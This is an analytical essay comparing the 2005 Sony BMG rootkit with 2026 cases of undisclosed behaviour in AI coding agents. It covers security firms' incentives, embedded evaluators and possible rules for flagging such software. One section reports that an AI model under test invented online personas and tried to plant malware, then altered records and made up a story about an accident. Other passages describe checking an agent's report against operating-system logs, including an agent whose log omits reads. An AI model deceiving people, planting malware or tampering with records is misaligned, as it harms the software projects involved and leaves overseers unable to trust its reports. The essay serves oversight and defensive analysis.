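Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). He said the team had been meaning to remove the marker, and the team did so on 1 July. Thereallo found the purpose understandable but objected to the method, since Anthropic could have sent the same information openly and documented it. Thereallo also thought the marker would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups,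 because a serious adversary could easily defeat it.

Other reactions were much harsher. AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reported a Chinese regulator's warning of a "security backdoor". Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool and put it on a list of high-risk software, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). "Backdoor" is the wrong word for the marker Thereallo found, because a backdoor is normally a secret way into a computer and the marker only sent information out. But it was still concealed behaviour in a program that can read files and run commands, even though Anthropic had a good reason for wanting the information.

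Antivirus software had little chance of noticing the marker, because Anthropic had properly signed the program and the message was a normal sentence in a request the program had to send anyway. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) advised worried developers to record the exact versions of their AI tools and to capture complete requests in a test environment. Checking versions would not have revealed xAI's change of settings, but capturing requests could have exposed both Grok Build's uploads and Claude Code's punctuation. Capturing requests is slow work for specialists, though, and few customers will do it.

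### In the model's own choices

An AI agent may act deceptively even if its developer has hidden nothing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model invented online identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a real software project. After the malware was discovered, the model altered records and made up a story about an accident, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent creates fake personas, plants malware during UK security test*. Nobody had told it to do this. The institute had switched off some of the model's safeguards and given it internet access, a combination that the public does not get. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

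It does show that a security firm can't assume an AI agent is safe because the software running it is clean. A scanner would have found nothing wrong with the software that ran the model, because the plan was not in its code. Monitoring tools could have recorded the commands and connections on the test computer, and a malware scanner might have recognised the malicious code. But many of the individual steps, such as sending an email or proposing a change to a project, are things programmers do every day. They were misconduct because of their purpose and the false identities behind them.

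### Comparing two views

Rootkit detectors found XCP without any information specific to Sony BMG. RootkitRevealer, which Russinovich had written with Bryce Cogswell, made two lists of the files and registry entries on a computer, one by querying Windows in the usual way and the other by reading the stored data directly. XCP's cloaking driver, Aries, could remove entries from the first list but not the second, so anything that appeared only on the second was hidden.

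More specific queries to Windows would not have revealed the hidden files. Russinovich found that if a program requested one by its exact name, Aries reported that the file did not exist. The second list was useful because Aries did not affect it.

Russinovich confirmed the finding by inspecting the table of function addresses that Aries had altered. All of the addresses should have pointed into the kernel file, but some pointed elsewhere. The 64-bit versions of Windows already had a protection designed to crash the computer if anything changed this table, so an AI developer could not simply copy Aries today.

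The closest equivalent for an agent would be to compare its report of what it did with the operating system's record. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent reports that it edited two files and ran a test. The operating system can record which programs the agent started, which files they opened and which servers they contacted. If the record also shows that the agent opened a password file in another folder, the user has good reason to ask why.

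Programs like Grok Build usually keep a third record, a list of the actions the model has requested, which would help establish who was responsible. If the operating system recorded an upload that the model never requested, the developer probably built it into the program, as xAI did. If the model requested the action but left it out of its report, the problem lies with the model. The list is less independent than the operating system's record because the developer's program writes it, but a mismatch would still be informative.

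Researchers have already used simpler versions of this method. Cereblab compared an instruction not to open a file with the data that left the computer, and Korman compared a request he had just made with Microsoft's log. Both knew in advance what a truthful record should contain, so they did not need a complete second view. But such tests reveal only what the tester thought to check, on the day of the test.

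The comparison is less reliable for agents than for rootkits. RootkitRevealer compared two lists of the same things, and few legitimate programs make files disappear from one of them. An agent's report is a summary. A single search command can open thousands of files, which nobody wants listed, so most differences between the report and the record will be harmless. A person or another AI model has to decide which omissions matter. Errors in the report can also be unintentional.

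The second record must also be beyond the agent's control. Mythos 5's attempt to alter records shows why a log that the agent can edit is a poor check. The operating system's record covers only the user's computer, so it would not have helped find Copilot's missing entries. For that, a customer would need an independent record from inside Microsoft's cloud.

### Why an honest agent looks like an intruder

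An attacker who breaks into a programmer's computer typically looks through the files, searches for passwords, runs scripts and connects to a remote server. A programming agent may do all of this in its first few minutes because the user asked it to. For example, to test whether a website can reach its database, the agent may need to read the file containing the database password. It may then write a short script, run it, delete it and try another.

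A digital signature shows that the program came from Anthropic or Google and that nobody has altered it since, but not who is directing it at a given moment. The same signed agent can act on its user's request, a hidden instruction on a web page or a setting from the developer's server, and the operating system may record exactly the same commands in each case.

Behavioural detection is therefore prone to false alarms about agents, which is probably why SentinelOne blocked Google's Antigravity as ransomware. A security firm can reduce such alarms by exempting well-known agents, but exempting the whole program also exempts a hijacked agent and any misconduct by the developer. Such an exemption would repeat part of the mistake of 2005, when firms gave XCP the benefit of the doubt because of who had made it. A narrower exemption is safer. For example, the firm could let an agent run scripts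 inside the project folder but still ask the user before the agent reads passwords stored elsewhere. But users who are asked too often will probably start approving everything.

### What current products look for

Bitdefender, which responded to XCP in 2005, now sells companies an inventory of the AI software on their Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a promotional article, says the inventory recognises more than 50 agents and 70,000 "skills", add-ons that give agents new abilities. The inventory also lists connections between AI software and other systems, which are often single entries in a configuration file and so don't appear in an ordinary list of installed programs. Claude Desktop's browser connection was an entry of this kind, though the reports about it concerned Macs.

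The inventory records which AI software is present and how it is configured, but not how people use it. It does not read prompts, chat histories or the full contents of files, and it records where a tool may connect but does not track the data the tool sends. This is good for employees' privacy. It also means that a company could have used the inventory to find Grok Build on its computers, but not to discover that Grok Build was uploading the company's code.

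Bitdefender's AI Guardian, a free tool for Macs, checks an agent's actions before they happen. It blocks prompt injection, tampered tools and unauthorised access to passwords, according to *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 2026). Prompt injection and tampered tools are attacks by outsiders on an agent that would otherwise behave well. Blocking access to passwords could also stop an agent whose model generates a command to read a password file without any outside attack. But a tool that checks the actions a model proposes might still miss an upload that the developer's program carries out without input from the model.

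ESET, another antivirus firm, has concentrated on malicious add-ons. Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that ESET had examined 900,000 skills in public collections. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious from around 10,000 to over 25,000. One set of tools offered legitimate security testing but could also steal passwords and keep lasting control of a computer. Antivirus firms are used to this kind of work, since the add-ons are files from strangers that an analyst can collect and take apart.

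These products and studies mainly address hijacked agents and malicious add-ons. None of the descriptions mentions checking whether an agent's developer collects more than it admits. Huxiu makes the same complaint about security guidance for agents, which it says deals with outside attackers and models that go out of control, while in ZCode's case the maker's own component sent the data. Huxiu also says that no rule in these frameworks, among which it counts the EU's AI Act, restrains the makers. That goes too far if readers take it to mean that makers can do as they like, because general privacy law, such as the EU rule that Hanff cited against Anthropic, still applies to them.

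Independent researchers and developers, rather than antivirus products, exposed Grok Build's uploads, ZCode's packages and Claude Code's marker. Huxiu suggests that makers publish what data their agents send and keep a log of it that users can read on their own computers. A security product could then compare that log with the connections it observes, as RootkitRevealer compared its two lists. Huxiu doubts that many makers will do this unless corporate customers demand it or another chance discovery embarrasses them.

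## How do security firms' incentives differ when the maker is an AI developer?

Several of the largest security firms now buy AI models from companies whose software they may have to judge. Nobody has shown that an antivirus firm depended on Sony BMG in this way in 2005. Security firms also earn money by protecting customers from AI agents, which gives them a stronger reason to find fault with AI software than they had with music CDs. The companies' own announcements document both incentives, but any claim that either has changed a verdict rests mostly on inference.

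### Gains and losses in 2005

Kaminsky thought antivirus firms had held back partly because Sony "possibly represents a significant opportunity", but he named no deal that any firm was hoping for. The known contacts were modest. Symantec had worked with First 4 Internet on imaging software, and F-Secure had warned Sony BMG about the rootkit. Fear of a lawsuit is a somewhat better supported explanation, because Pierre Vandevenne said some firms did not know how to tackle XCP legally.

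Microsoft wanted media companies on Windows, but Schneier pointed out that customers would blame Microsoft for any crashes XCP caused.

F-Secure had a rootkit detector to sell, so it stood to gain from alarm about rootkits. Yet in October it acted against that interest by holding back its report.

The maker's incentives matter too, because a maker that keeps defending its software is harder to confront. Halderman and Felten explain that First 4 Internet, a start-up with few assets and little reputation, had less to lose by taking risks than Sony BMG, which had a valuable brand to protect. Sony BMG could drop First 4 Internet's XCP software and go on selling music. An AI developer usually writes its own agent, which may be one of its main products. The developer can't blame a supplier or abandon the product so easily, so it may dispute a security firm's label for longer.

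### Which firms buy from AI developers?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Broadcom, Cisco, Microsoft, Google and Apple. More than 40 other organisations got access.

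Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. After that, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model and $125 per million it produces. In October Anthropic expanded a separate programme for security professionals, with three levels of access and models that refuse fewer security tasks. Project Glasswing's members move into one of those levels.

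OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Cloudflare and Zscaler were among the first companies to sign up, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for security teams, and Trail of Bits was one of the first recipients.

In August OpenAI went further and let approved partners build its models into the products and services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Sophos, Fortinet and Akamai among these partners, along with several companies from the earlier programme. The partners keep control of the model, and their customers get no direct access to it. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate products before launch.

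Some of these partnerships may not have produced anything yet. Cisco said it was "exploring how to integrate" the models, and Akamai was looking forward to evaluating possible uses.

| Company | Tie to Anthropic | Tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco | Project Glasswing launch partners | Trusted access; may build models into products |
| Broadcom | Project Glasswing launch partner | None announced in these programmes |
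| Zscaler | None announced in Project Glasswing | Trusted access |
| Sophos, Fortinet, Akamai | None announced in Project Glasswing | May build models into products |
| Trail of Bits | None announced in Project Glasswing | Usage credits |

Sophos and Microsoft had to deal with XCP in 2005, as did Symantec, whose business-security division Broadcom bought in 2019.

Malwarebytes and Antiy, the two security firms that criticised Claude Desktop's undisclosed browser file, are not among the named partners of either developer. This is only weak evidence that they spoke up because they had no partnership to risk, since two firms are a small sample and Anthropic did not name all the organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Other firms may have said nothing because they thought a dormant text file was unimportant.

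A security firm's commercial ties can easily mislead readers about its bias. Trail of Bits treated the same file as a nuisance rather than a security risk, and it received credits from OpenAI. Because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, any influence from the credits should have made Trail of Bits harsher.

### What could a firm lose by flagging its supplier?

The most valuable thing a firm could lose is access to the strongest models. If Anthropic cut off CrowdStrike but not Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike might find flaws more slowly than its competitor. If OpenAI cut off a firm that had built its models into a product, the firm would have to rebuild the product with another model. Anthropic's $100 million in credits matters less to large firms, because it would come to less than $2 million each if shared equally among more than 50 organisations.

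A paying customer can usually criticise its supplier without much risk, but a security firm that uses a restricted AI model takes a greater risk because the developer decides who gets access. This gives AI developers a power over security firms that Sony BMG never had.

Security firms have some protection if an AI developer cuts them off. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would still have a strong model if they lost one supplier. AI developers also need security firms to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A developer that cut off a firm after an accurate warning would draw more attention to the warning.

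The announcements contain no rule against criticising the developer's software, though the contracts are private. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have withdrawn access from a firm for flagging the developer's product. Security firms' dependence on AI developers is documented, but the claim that it makes them more lenient is an inference.

AI developers are also becoming competitors to security firms. Anthropic launched its first dedicated security product, Claude Code Security, in February 2026, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Mythos And 'Project Glasswing'*. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne and three other companies fell by between 5 and 11 percent after news of Anthropic's Mythos model. Investors feared that better AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products.

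A security firm could respond to this threat by working more closely with AI developers, to reassure investors that it will have the best models. It could also stress its independence, since an AI developer is poorly placed to police its own software. The fall in share prices shows that the threat is commercially serious, but not which response firms will choose.

Competition also affects the legal risk, because a security firm may lose its immunity for blocking a program if the program's maker is a rival. A record company like Sony BMG could hardly have claimed to compete with Symantec. Anthropic now has a stronger argument because it offers a tool for checking code, although a court might decide that such a tool does not compete with an antivirus program.

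### Reasons to speak up

CrowdStrike has a direct commercial reason to watch AI software. Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) said that Anthropic builds the model and CrowdStrike "secures AI where it executes". The company claimed to have sensors on every endpoint, meaning the laptops, servers and other machines in a customer's company, and to process a trillion events a day. Customers who pay for that protection would reasonably expect a warning if an AI program secretly uploaded their files.

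CrowdStrike's description leaves open who checks Anthropic's own programs. CrowdStrike can protect an agent from attackers without checking whether the developer has told users everything the agent does. As with Bitdefender's and ESET's work on agents, protection is easiest to sell when the threat comes from an outsider, whereas a warning about the developer would be a warning about a business partner.

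Customers may push security firms to go further. Kaminsky argued that people buy antivirus software to control their computers, not just to keep them safe, since the safest computer is one that is turned off. Companies that use AI agents have even more reason to want control than people who played music CDs. For example, xAI's Grok Build could upload a company's whole codebase, including old passwords. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code also created a need for tools that could find the program on employees' computers.

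Kaminsky also predicted that security firms willing to act against the next company to behave as Sony had would take business from firms that were unwilling. Schneier's praise for F-Secure shows that speaking early can improve a firm's reputation, but neither he nor Kaminsky offered evidence that customers changed products because a firm spoke early. In the main AI cases of 2026, independent researchers and developers spoke first, so most of the credit for discovery was no longer available to security firms.

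Pressure to speak early can lead firms to issue bad warnings as well as good ones. A firm that sells protection against AI agents benefits when people fear agents, whether or not the fear is justified. Malwarebytes nonetheless rejected Hanff's word "spyware" in favour of a milder description, though "spyware" would probably have attracted more readers.

### Microsoft

Microsoft makes Windows, the antivirus program Defender and the AI assistant Copilot, and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* describes a closer exchange than most security firms have, in which OpenAI gives Microsoft its most capable models for security work and Microsoft commits its whole cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models and infrastructure and the two companies' shared customers.

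Microsoft can protect OpenAI from hackers and still warn Windows users about OpenAI's software, but the two jobs could conflict if an OpenAI program concealed something from its users. Defender would then have to flag software from a company that Microsoft had promised to protect and in which it had a large financial interest. Microsoft also has a tie to Anthropic through its membership in Project Glasswing.

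The conflict of interest is clearest with Microsoft, which makes both Defender and Copilot. In a documented decision, the company judged its own product and planned not to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log. This does not show that Defender favoured Copilot, because Defender had nothing to detect on the customer's PC.

Microsoft has the opposite incentive with agents that compete with Copilot, because a Defender warning could steer users away from a rival on almost any Windows computer. Even an accurate warning might look self-serving, and the rival could cite it in a lawsuit. Microsoft might therefore hesitate to flag competitors as well as partners. Publishing the evidence for a detection would help in both cases, because outsiders could repeat the test.

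### Google

Google makes the Chrome browser, the Android operating system with its built-in scanner Play Protect, the Gemini models and the programming agent Antigravity. It competes with Anthropic but has also invested billions of dollars in the company, and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

Google controls how Chrome handles browser files like Claude Desktop's, so it could make Chrome ask users before accepting a connection to another program. That might protect users and hinder Anthropic, a competitor, but it could also reduce the value of Google's investment in Anthropic. Halderman and Felten described a similar mix of interests in 2005. Sony's portable music players competed with Apple's, so Sony BMG had a reason to design copy protection that weakened Apple.

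Google would also have to apply a strict rule to its own software. A rule against undisclosed installations could cover Chrome's download of Gemini Nano. Google therefore has a reason to prefer a looser rule, but there is no evidence that it chose one for that reason.

Play Protect did badly in the 2025 stalkerware test, although Google has no obvious reason to favour the makers of stalkerware. If Play Protect missed an AI developer's misconduct, poor detection would be at least as plausible an explanation as favouritism.

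### Does a firm's country matter?

Antiy, a Chinese company, judged Claude Desktop more harshly than Malwarebytes did. It risked little by criticising Anthropic, because the American company does not sell its models in China. Antiy may have gained from the criticism, because Chinese customers had reason to distrust American AI tools and a Chinese regulator later warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code.

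A simpler explanation for Antiy's report is that it relied heavily on Hanff's. Antiy's country may have affected the report's tone, but the criticism itself was not specific to Chinese firms, since Malwarebytes, which is American, also objected to the silent installation.

American firms announced both the most complete removal of XCP and some of the most limited removals, so the response did not divide by country either.

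One severe report about Claude Desktop cannot establish that Antiy has a national bias. A better test would compare its verdicts on similar behaviour by American and Chinese developers, including Zhipu, whose ZCode uploaded encrypted packages of users' work. If Antiy were consistently milder about the Chinese programs, it would be reasonable to suspect bias.

### The incentives compared

Vandevenne, who had contacts in the industry, reported legal uncertainty as a reason for silence in 2005 but did not name the firms. The other incentives in the table are linked to verdicts only by timing or by guesses about motives.

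| Incentive | Sony BMG in 2005 | AI developers in 2026 | Evidence that it affected a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business with the maker | A possible partner, by Kaminsky's guess | Firms buy restricted models and may build them into products | Only inferred in both years |
| Fear of a lawsuit | Unclear law on removing copy protection | Disputes over labels, especially with a developer that sells security tools | Vandevenne's remark for 2005; none for 2026 |
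| Platform owner's interests | Microsoft wanted media companies on Windows but disliked crashes | Microsoft and Google make agents and have invested in AI developers | Only inferred |
| Protection to sell | F-Secure had a rootkit detector | Several firms sell tools that find or monitor agents | None; F-Secure delayed its report |
| Customers' wish for control | PC owners wanted to remove XCP | Companies want to protect code and passwords | Most firms acted after public anger in 2005; unclear for 2026 |
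| Credit for speaking first | Schneier praised F-Secure | Available, but independent researchers usually spoke first | None |

Security firms now have stronger incentives both to stay quiet and to speak out. A firm's possible loss is more concrete than the vague "opportunity" Kaminsky imagined, but the market for protection is also more concrete. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different firms. CrowdStrike has close ties to both developers, while a smaller firm with no access to lose can compete for customers by being outspoken.

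### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have also begun to let outside evaluators test models and review safety practices from inside the company. These evaluators can examine internal systems that a security firm cannot reach. In return, they accept limits on what they publish.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in private talks, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Another source told Reuters that evaluators might need the same information to judge a model's risks.

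Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff members received company equipment, office space and internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

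*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's terms, the categories include customer data, confidential legal communications and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

Three weeks later, Anthropic extensively redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

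METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. That right seems much broader than the categories in the October announcement, although the assessment may have had separate terms. METR was at least able to tell readers that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

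Two pilot projects give outside evaluators narrower access than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

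OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

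By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo's right to discuss these limits was therefore useful within weeks, because without it readers might have mistaken an inconclusive result for reassurance.

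Security firms have less access to AI developers' systems than METR and Apollo do, but more freedom to publish. A firm can install a developer's program, record what it does and publish the results without the developer's approval. F-Secure had that freedom with XCP in October 2005 and did not use it. METR and Apollo can at least disclose that something is missing from a report, whereas a security firm that decides against a warning usually leaves no public record of the decision.

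Evaluators face a further problem when the developer pays them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also one of OpenAI's security partners, so it does business with both Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

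## What rule should a security firm follow?

Published criteria and court rulings limit the words a security firm can safely use, but they don't settle when it should warn customers or what it should remove. A firm could follow one of three rules. Under a behaviour rule, it judges a program by what it does, regardless of who made it. Under a graded rule, it also weighs the maker's intent and the harm, and uses words like "malware" only for the worst cases. Under a reporting rule, it describes what it found and lets the computer's user or administrator decide what to do.

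The arguments from 2005 were about music CDs, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Several people who wrote about Claude Desktop and Claude Code in 2026 reasoned similarly, but they judged particular products and did not propose a general rule.

### Judging behaviour and ignoring the name

Schneier thought XCP's rootkit differed from a criminal's only in having a multinational's name behind it, which implies that security firms should treat both the same way. Seltzer (2005), in *When Vendors Install Malware*, made a similar argument three days after the story broke. He had nothing against copy protection, since he earned his living from intellectual property. But he asked why anyone else couldn't put malware on his computer without telling him if Sony could. A security firm that excuses one company's hidden software needs a better reason than that company's fame to refuse the next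 company's.

Kaminsky wrote that antivirus firms cannot "take money from users and provide services to Sony". He also mocked the excuse that they were waiting for Sony BMG's uninstaller, pointing out that nobody waits for a worm's author to clean up after it.

Among those who judged AI software, the Chinese firm Antiy came closest to this rule. Antiy accepted that Anthropic had an ordinary reason for having Claude Desktop put a file in browsers' folders, which was to let Claude work with web pages, but still called the behaviour highly dangerous. Hanff, who discovered the file, wrote on That Privacy Guy that "dormant capability is not safe capability." But he also held Anthropic's reputation for caring about safety against it, and a security firm that ignores who made the software would have to ignore that reputation too.

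The main advantage of the behaviour rule is that other people can repeat the test. An analyst can check whether a deleted file comes back, but not what Anthropic's engineers intended. A security firm that buys models from an AI developer could also defend an unwelcome verdict on that developer's software by showing that it applies the same test to everyone.

The obvious danger of a strict rule is that false alarms could disable programming agents that people need for their work. Kaminsky's comparison with worms doesn't help with this problem, because disabling a worm doesn't deprive users of anything they need.

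The behaviour rule can still work despite this objection if the firm separates warning from removal. Bad behaviour is enough reason to warn, but before a product removes anything automatically, the firm should also know what will stop working. A customer may lose a few minutes to a mistaken warning but can lose a day to a mistaken deletion.

### Grading by intent and harm

A company's security staff may find ransomware on one server and Claude Desktop's text file on 500 Macs. If their security product calls both malware, they can't tell which to deal with first. The graded rule reserves strong terms such as "malware" for serious cases. A US court has already taken that word to imply a nefarious purpose.

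Most of the outside experts who judged Anthropic's software reasoned this way. Malwarebytes and Noah Kenney both thought "spyware" too strong a word for the browser file, and eWeek pointed out that nobody had shown the three approved extensions to be malicious. Thereallo (2026) discovered the hidden marker in Claude Code, which could signal to Anthropic that a user was connecting through a reseller, and called it "not a malicious feature" but a weird choice for a developer tool.

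The problem with this rule is that a security firm can't observe intent and gets most of its evidence about it from the software's maker. First 4 Internet, for example, said its cloak was a "speed bump" against copying. A security firm that relies on makers' explanations will also tend to favour large companies, which have better lawyers and press officers than small ones. Symantec's description of the software hidden by XCP's cloak as "a legitimate application" illustrates this risk.

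Seltzer suggested a way around the problem. He accepted that a maker can't describe every detail of a complicated program, but saw "a line between being concise and being deceitful". He thought it was deceitful not to mention a rootkit and to prevent people from removing it. Sony BMG's licence even implied that users could delete the software. A firm that follows Seltzer can infer intent from what the maker disclosed and how it treated people who wanted to remove the program. This makes the graded rule more reliable, but brings it much closer to the behaviour rule.

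Even then, the inference about intent can be weak. Claude Desktop's installation notes could have left out one configuration file simply to stay short. Creating folders for browsers that weren't on the computer is harder to excuse. Restoring deleted files looks like contempt for the user's decision, but rewriting them at every launch may just have been the simplest way to keep them up to date. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the cause was carelessness and still not be sure.

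### Leaving the decision to the user

The same file can be welcome on one computer and unacceptable on another. A person who wants Claude to fill in forms in Chrome needs Claude Desktop's browser connection. Hanff did not want it, and a hospital might forbid it. A security firm usually doesn't know which kind of customer it has, so under the reporting rule it states the facts and offers the customer a choice.

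Kaminsky's draft warning about XCP was an early version of this. Malwarebytes took a similar view of AI agents in its post on Claude Code's marker, writing that one decision by a vendor can make a trusted tool unacceptable "for some organizations". It did not make this a rule for its products.

A firm that follows the reporting rule still has to judge which of an agent's many actions are worth reporting. It also has to decide what its product does when a user closes the warning without reading it. With XCP, for example, a sensible default would have been to disable the cloak and leave the copy protection alone until the user chose.

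The more serious problem is that people stop reading warnings. Antiy wrote that after repeated requests, "most people choose to grant permanent authorization". It gave no data, but the claim is plausible to anyone who has clicked through cookie notices. A warning can also be too vague to help even a careful reader. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a dialog in which Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project's folder. The dialog does not mention that if the user agrees, settings in that folder can start programs with the user's full permissions.

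Hanff's proposals to Anthropic show how to ask users fewer and better questions. He wanted Claude Desktop to install the browser file only after the user had installed the Claude extension, and only in that browser. Installing the extension would then count as consent, so the user would not need to answer a separate prompt weeks earlier. He also wanted a page in the app's settings that listed every connection it had made to other software and let the user turn each one off permanently. Hanff did not suggest it, but a security product could offer a similar page for all the AI tools on a computer and interrupt the user only when the list changes.

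But two of his seven proposals would add prompts, one when Claude Desktop first starts and one when the extension first connects. In companies, an administrator can decide once for everybody, so the reporting rule probably works better there than at home.

### Five tests on four programs

Five tests help to compare the rules. Did the maker tell users about the behaviour before installation? Can users find the behaviour with ordinary tools? Does the program respect a refusal? Can users remove the program permanently without damaging the computer? Does it avoid giving attackers a new opening?

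XCP, MediaMax and Claude Desktop (as reported in April 2026) are real cases. The fourth program is a hypothetical programming agent. Its user lets it read any file on the computer, and its developer promises a complete log of what it does. The log omits every file the agent reads outside the project folder, though the operating system records those reads. The agent stops when told to and uninstalls cleanly.

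| Test | XCP | MediaMax | Claude Desktop, April 2026 | Agent with an incomplete log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told before installation | Fails: the licence did not mention the rootkit | Fails: the installer copied files before showing the licence | Fails: Anthropic did not mention the browser files | Fails: the developer promised a complete log |
| Visible to ordinary tools | Fails: the cloak hid it | Passes | Passes, for people who know where to look | Passes in the operating system's record, fails in the agent's log |
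| Refusal honoured | Passes: declining the licence stopped installation | Fails: the driver could run after a refusal | Fails: users had no chance to refuse | Passes |
| Removal lasts | Fails: no uninstaller, and deletion could disable the CD drive | Fails: the next disc copied the files again | Fails for the files, which came back until the user removed the app | Passes |
| No new opening for attackers | Fails: malware could use the cloak | Fails: any user could replace its program files | Disputed: a larger attack surface, but no demonstrated attack | Fails: a hijacker's reads would also go unlogged |

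XCP and MediaMax each fail four of the five tests. A firm that had run all five in 2005 would have had about as much reason to flag MediaMax as XCP.

Turning the results into a score would be a mistake, though. Claude Desktop fails on both notice and refusal because Anthropic never asked users for permission. XCP passes on refusal, but the people who accepted its licence did not know what they were accepting.

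The hypothetical agent does best in the table but may be the most worrying of the four. Most of the tests concern installation, and an agent's important actions come after that. Its false log also deprives users of their easiest way to check what else it does. Like XCP's cloak, the gap in the log can help outsiders. If an attacker hijacked the agent through a hidden instruction on a web page, the log would also omit what the agent read for the attacker.

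### The labels compared

The labels below follow from each rule's reasoning. A few resemble labels that firms have issued, such as Computer Associates' "trojan" and Symantec's "security risk" for XCP, but no firm has issued the rest.

| Program | Behaviour rule | Graded rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCP | Malware | Security risk | "Copy protection from a Sony BMG disc is hiding files. Other programs can hide the same way." |
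| MediaMax | Malware | Potentially unwanted, with a security flaw | "This disc installed software before you could accept or refuse it." |
| Claude Desktop | Unwanted software | Legitimate app with a poor installation practice | "Claude Desktop has set up a browser connection. It will return if you delete it." |
| Agent with an incomplete log | Software that conceals its activity | Undecided until the firm knows the cause | "This agent read 40 files that are missing from its log." |

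The three rules differ less on XCP than their wording suggests. All three would have justified an immediate warning and the removal of the cloak. The behaviour rule would also have pushed firms to remove the copy protection once they could do so safely, while the other two would have allowed them to leave it for customers who wanted to play the disc.

Under the behaviour rule, a firm could block the Claude Desktop file by default. Under the graded rule, it might take no action beyond publishing a blog post, as Malwarebytes did. A notice in the product seems better because the facts are certain, the harm is small and some users want the feature.

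The possible rules differ most when a log is incomplete. The developer may have written a filter to keep certain reads out of the log, or it may have omitted them by mistake, as Microsoft apparently did with Copilot's audit log. If the AI model writes the log itself, the model may have left the reads out. A firm that grades by intent would have to find out which of these happened before choosing a label. It might need the developer's help to do so, and the customer would go on trusting the log in the meantime.

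A security firm can therefore issue a first warning before it knows a program's intent. It can use the behaviour rule to decide whether to warn and the reporting rule to decide what to write. It needs to know more about intent and harm before it calls a program malware or removes it automatically. Programs that are doing serious damage should be an exception. If a firm finds an agent sending out customers' passwords, for example, it should block the transfer before it investigates the intent.

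### When the program changes after the verdict

Anthropic released six versions of Claude Desktop between 5 and 23 June 2026, and each could have made an earlier verdict on the software out of date. Hanff worried that Anthropic could later add abilities to the browser connection without any further installation that a user would notice.

A firm can partly address this by attaching a version and a date to its verdicts. China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, did something similar for Claude Code's marker. It told users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the marker, AFP reported. Anyone who upgraded could then ignore the warning.

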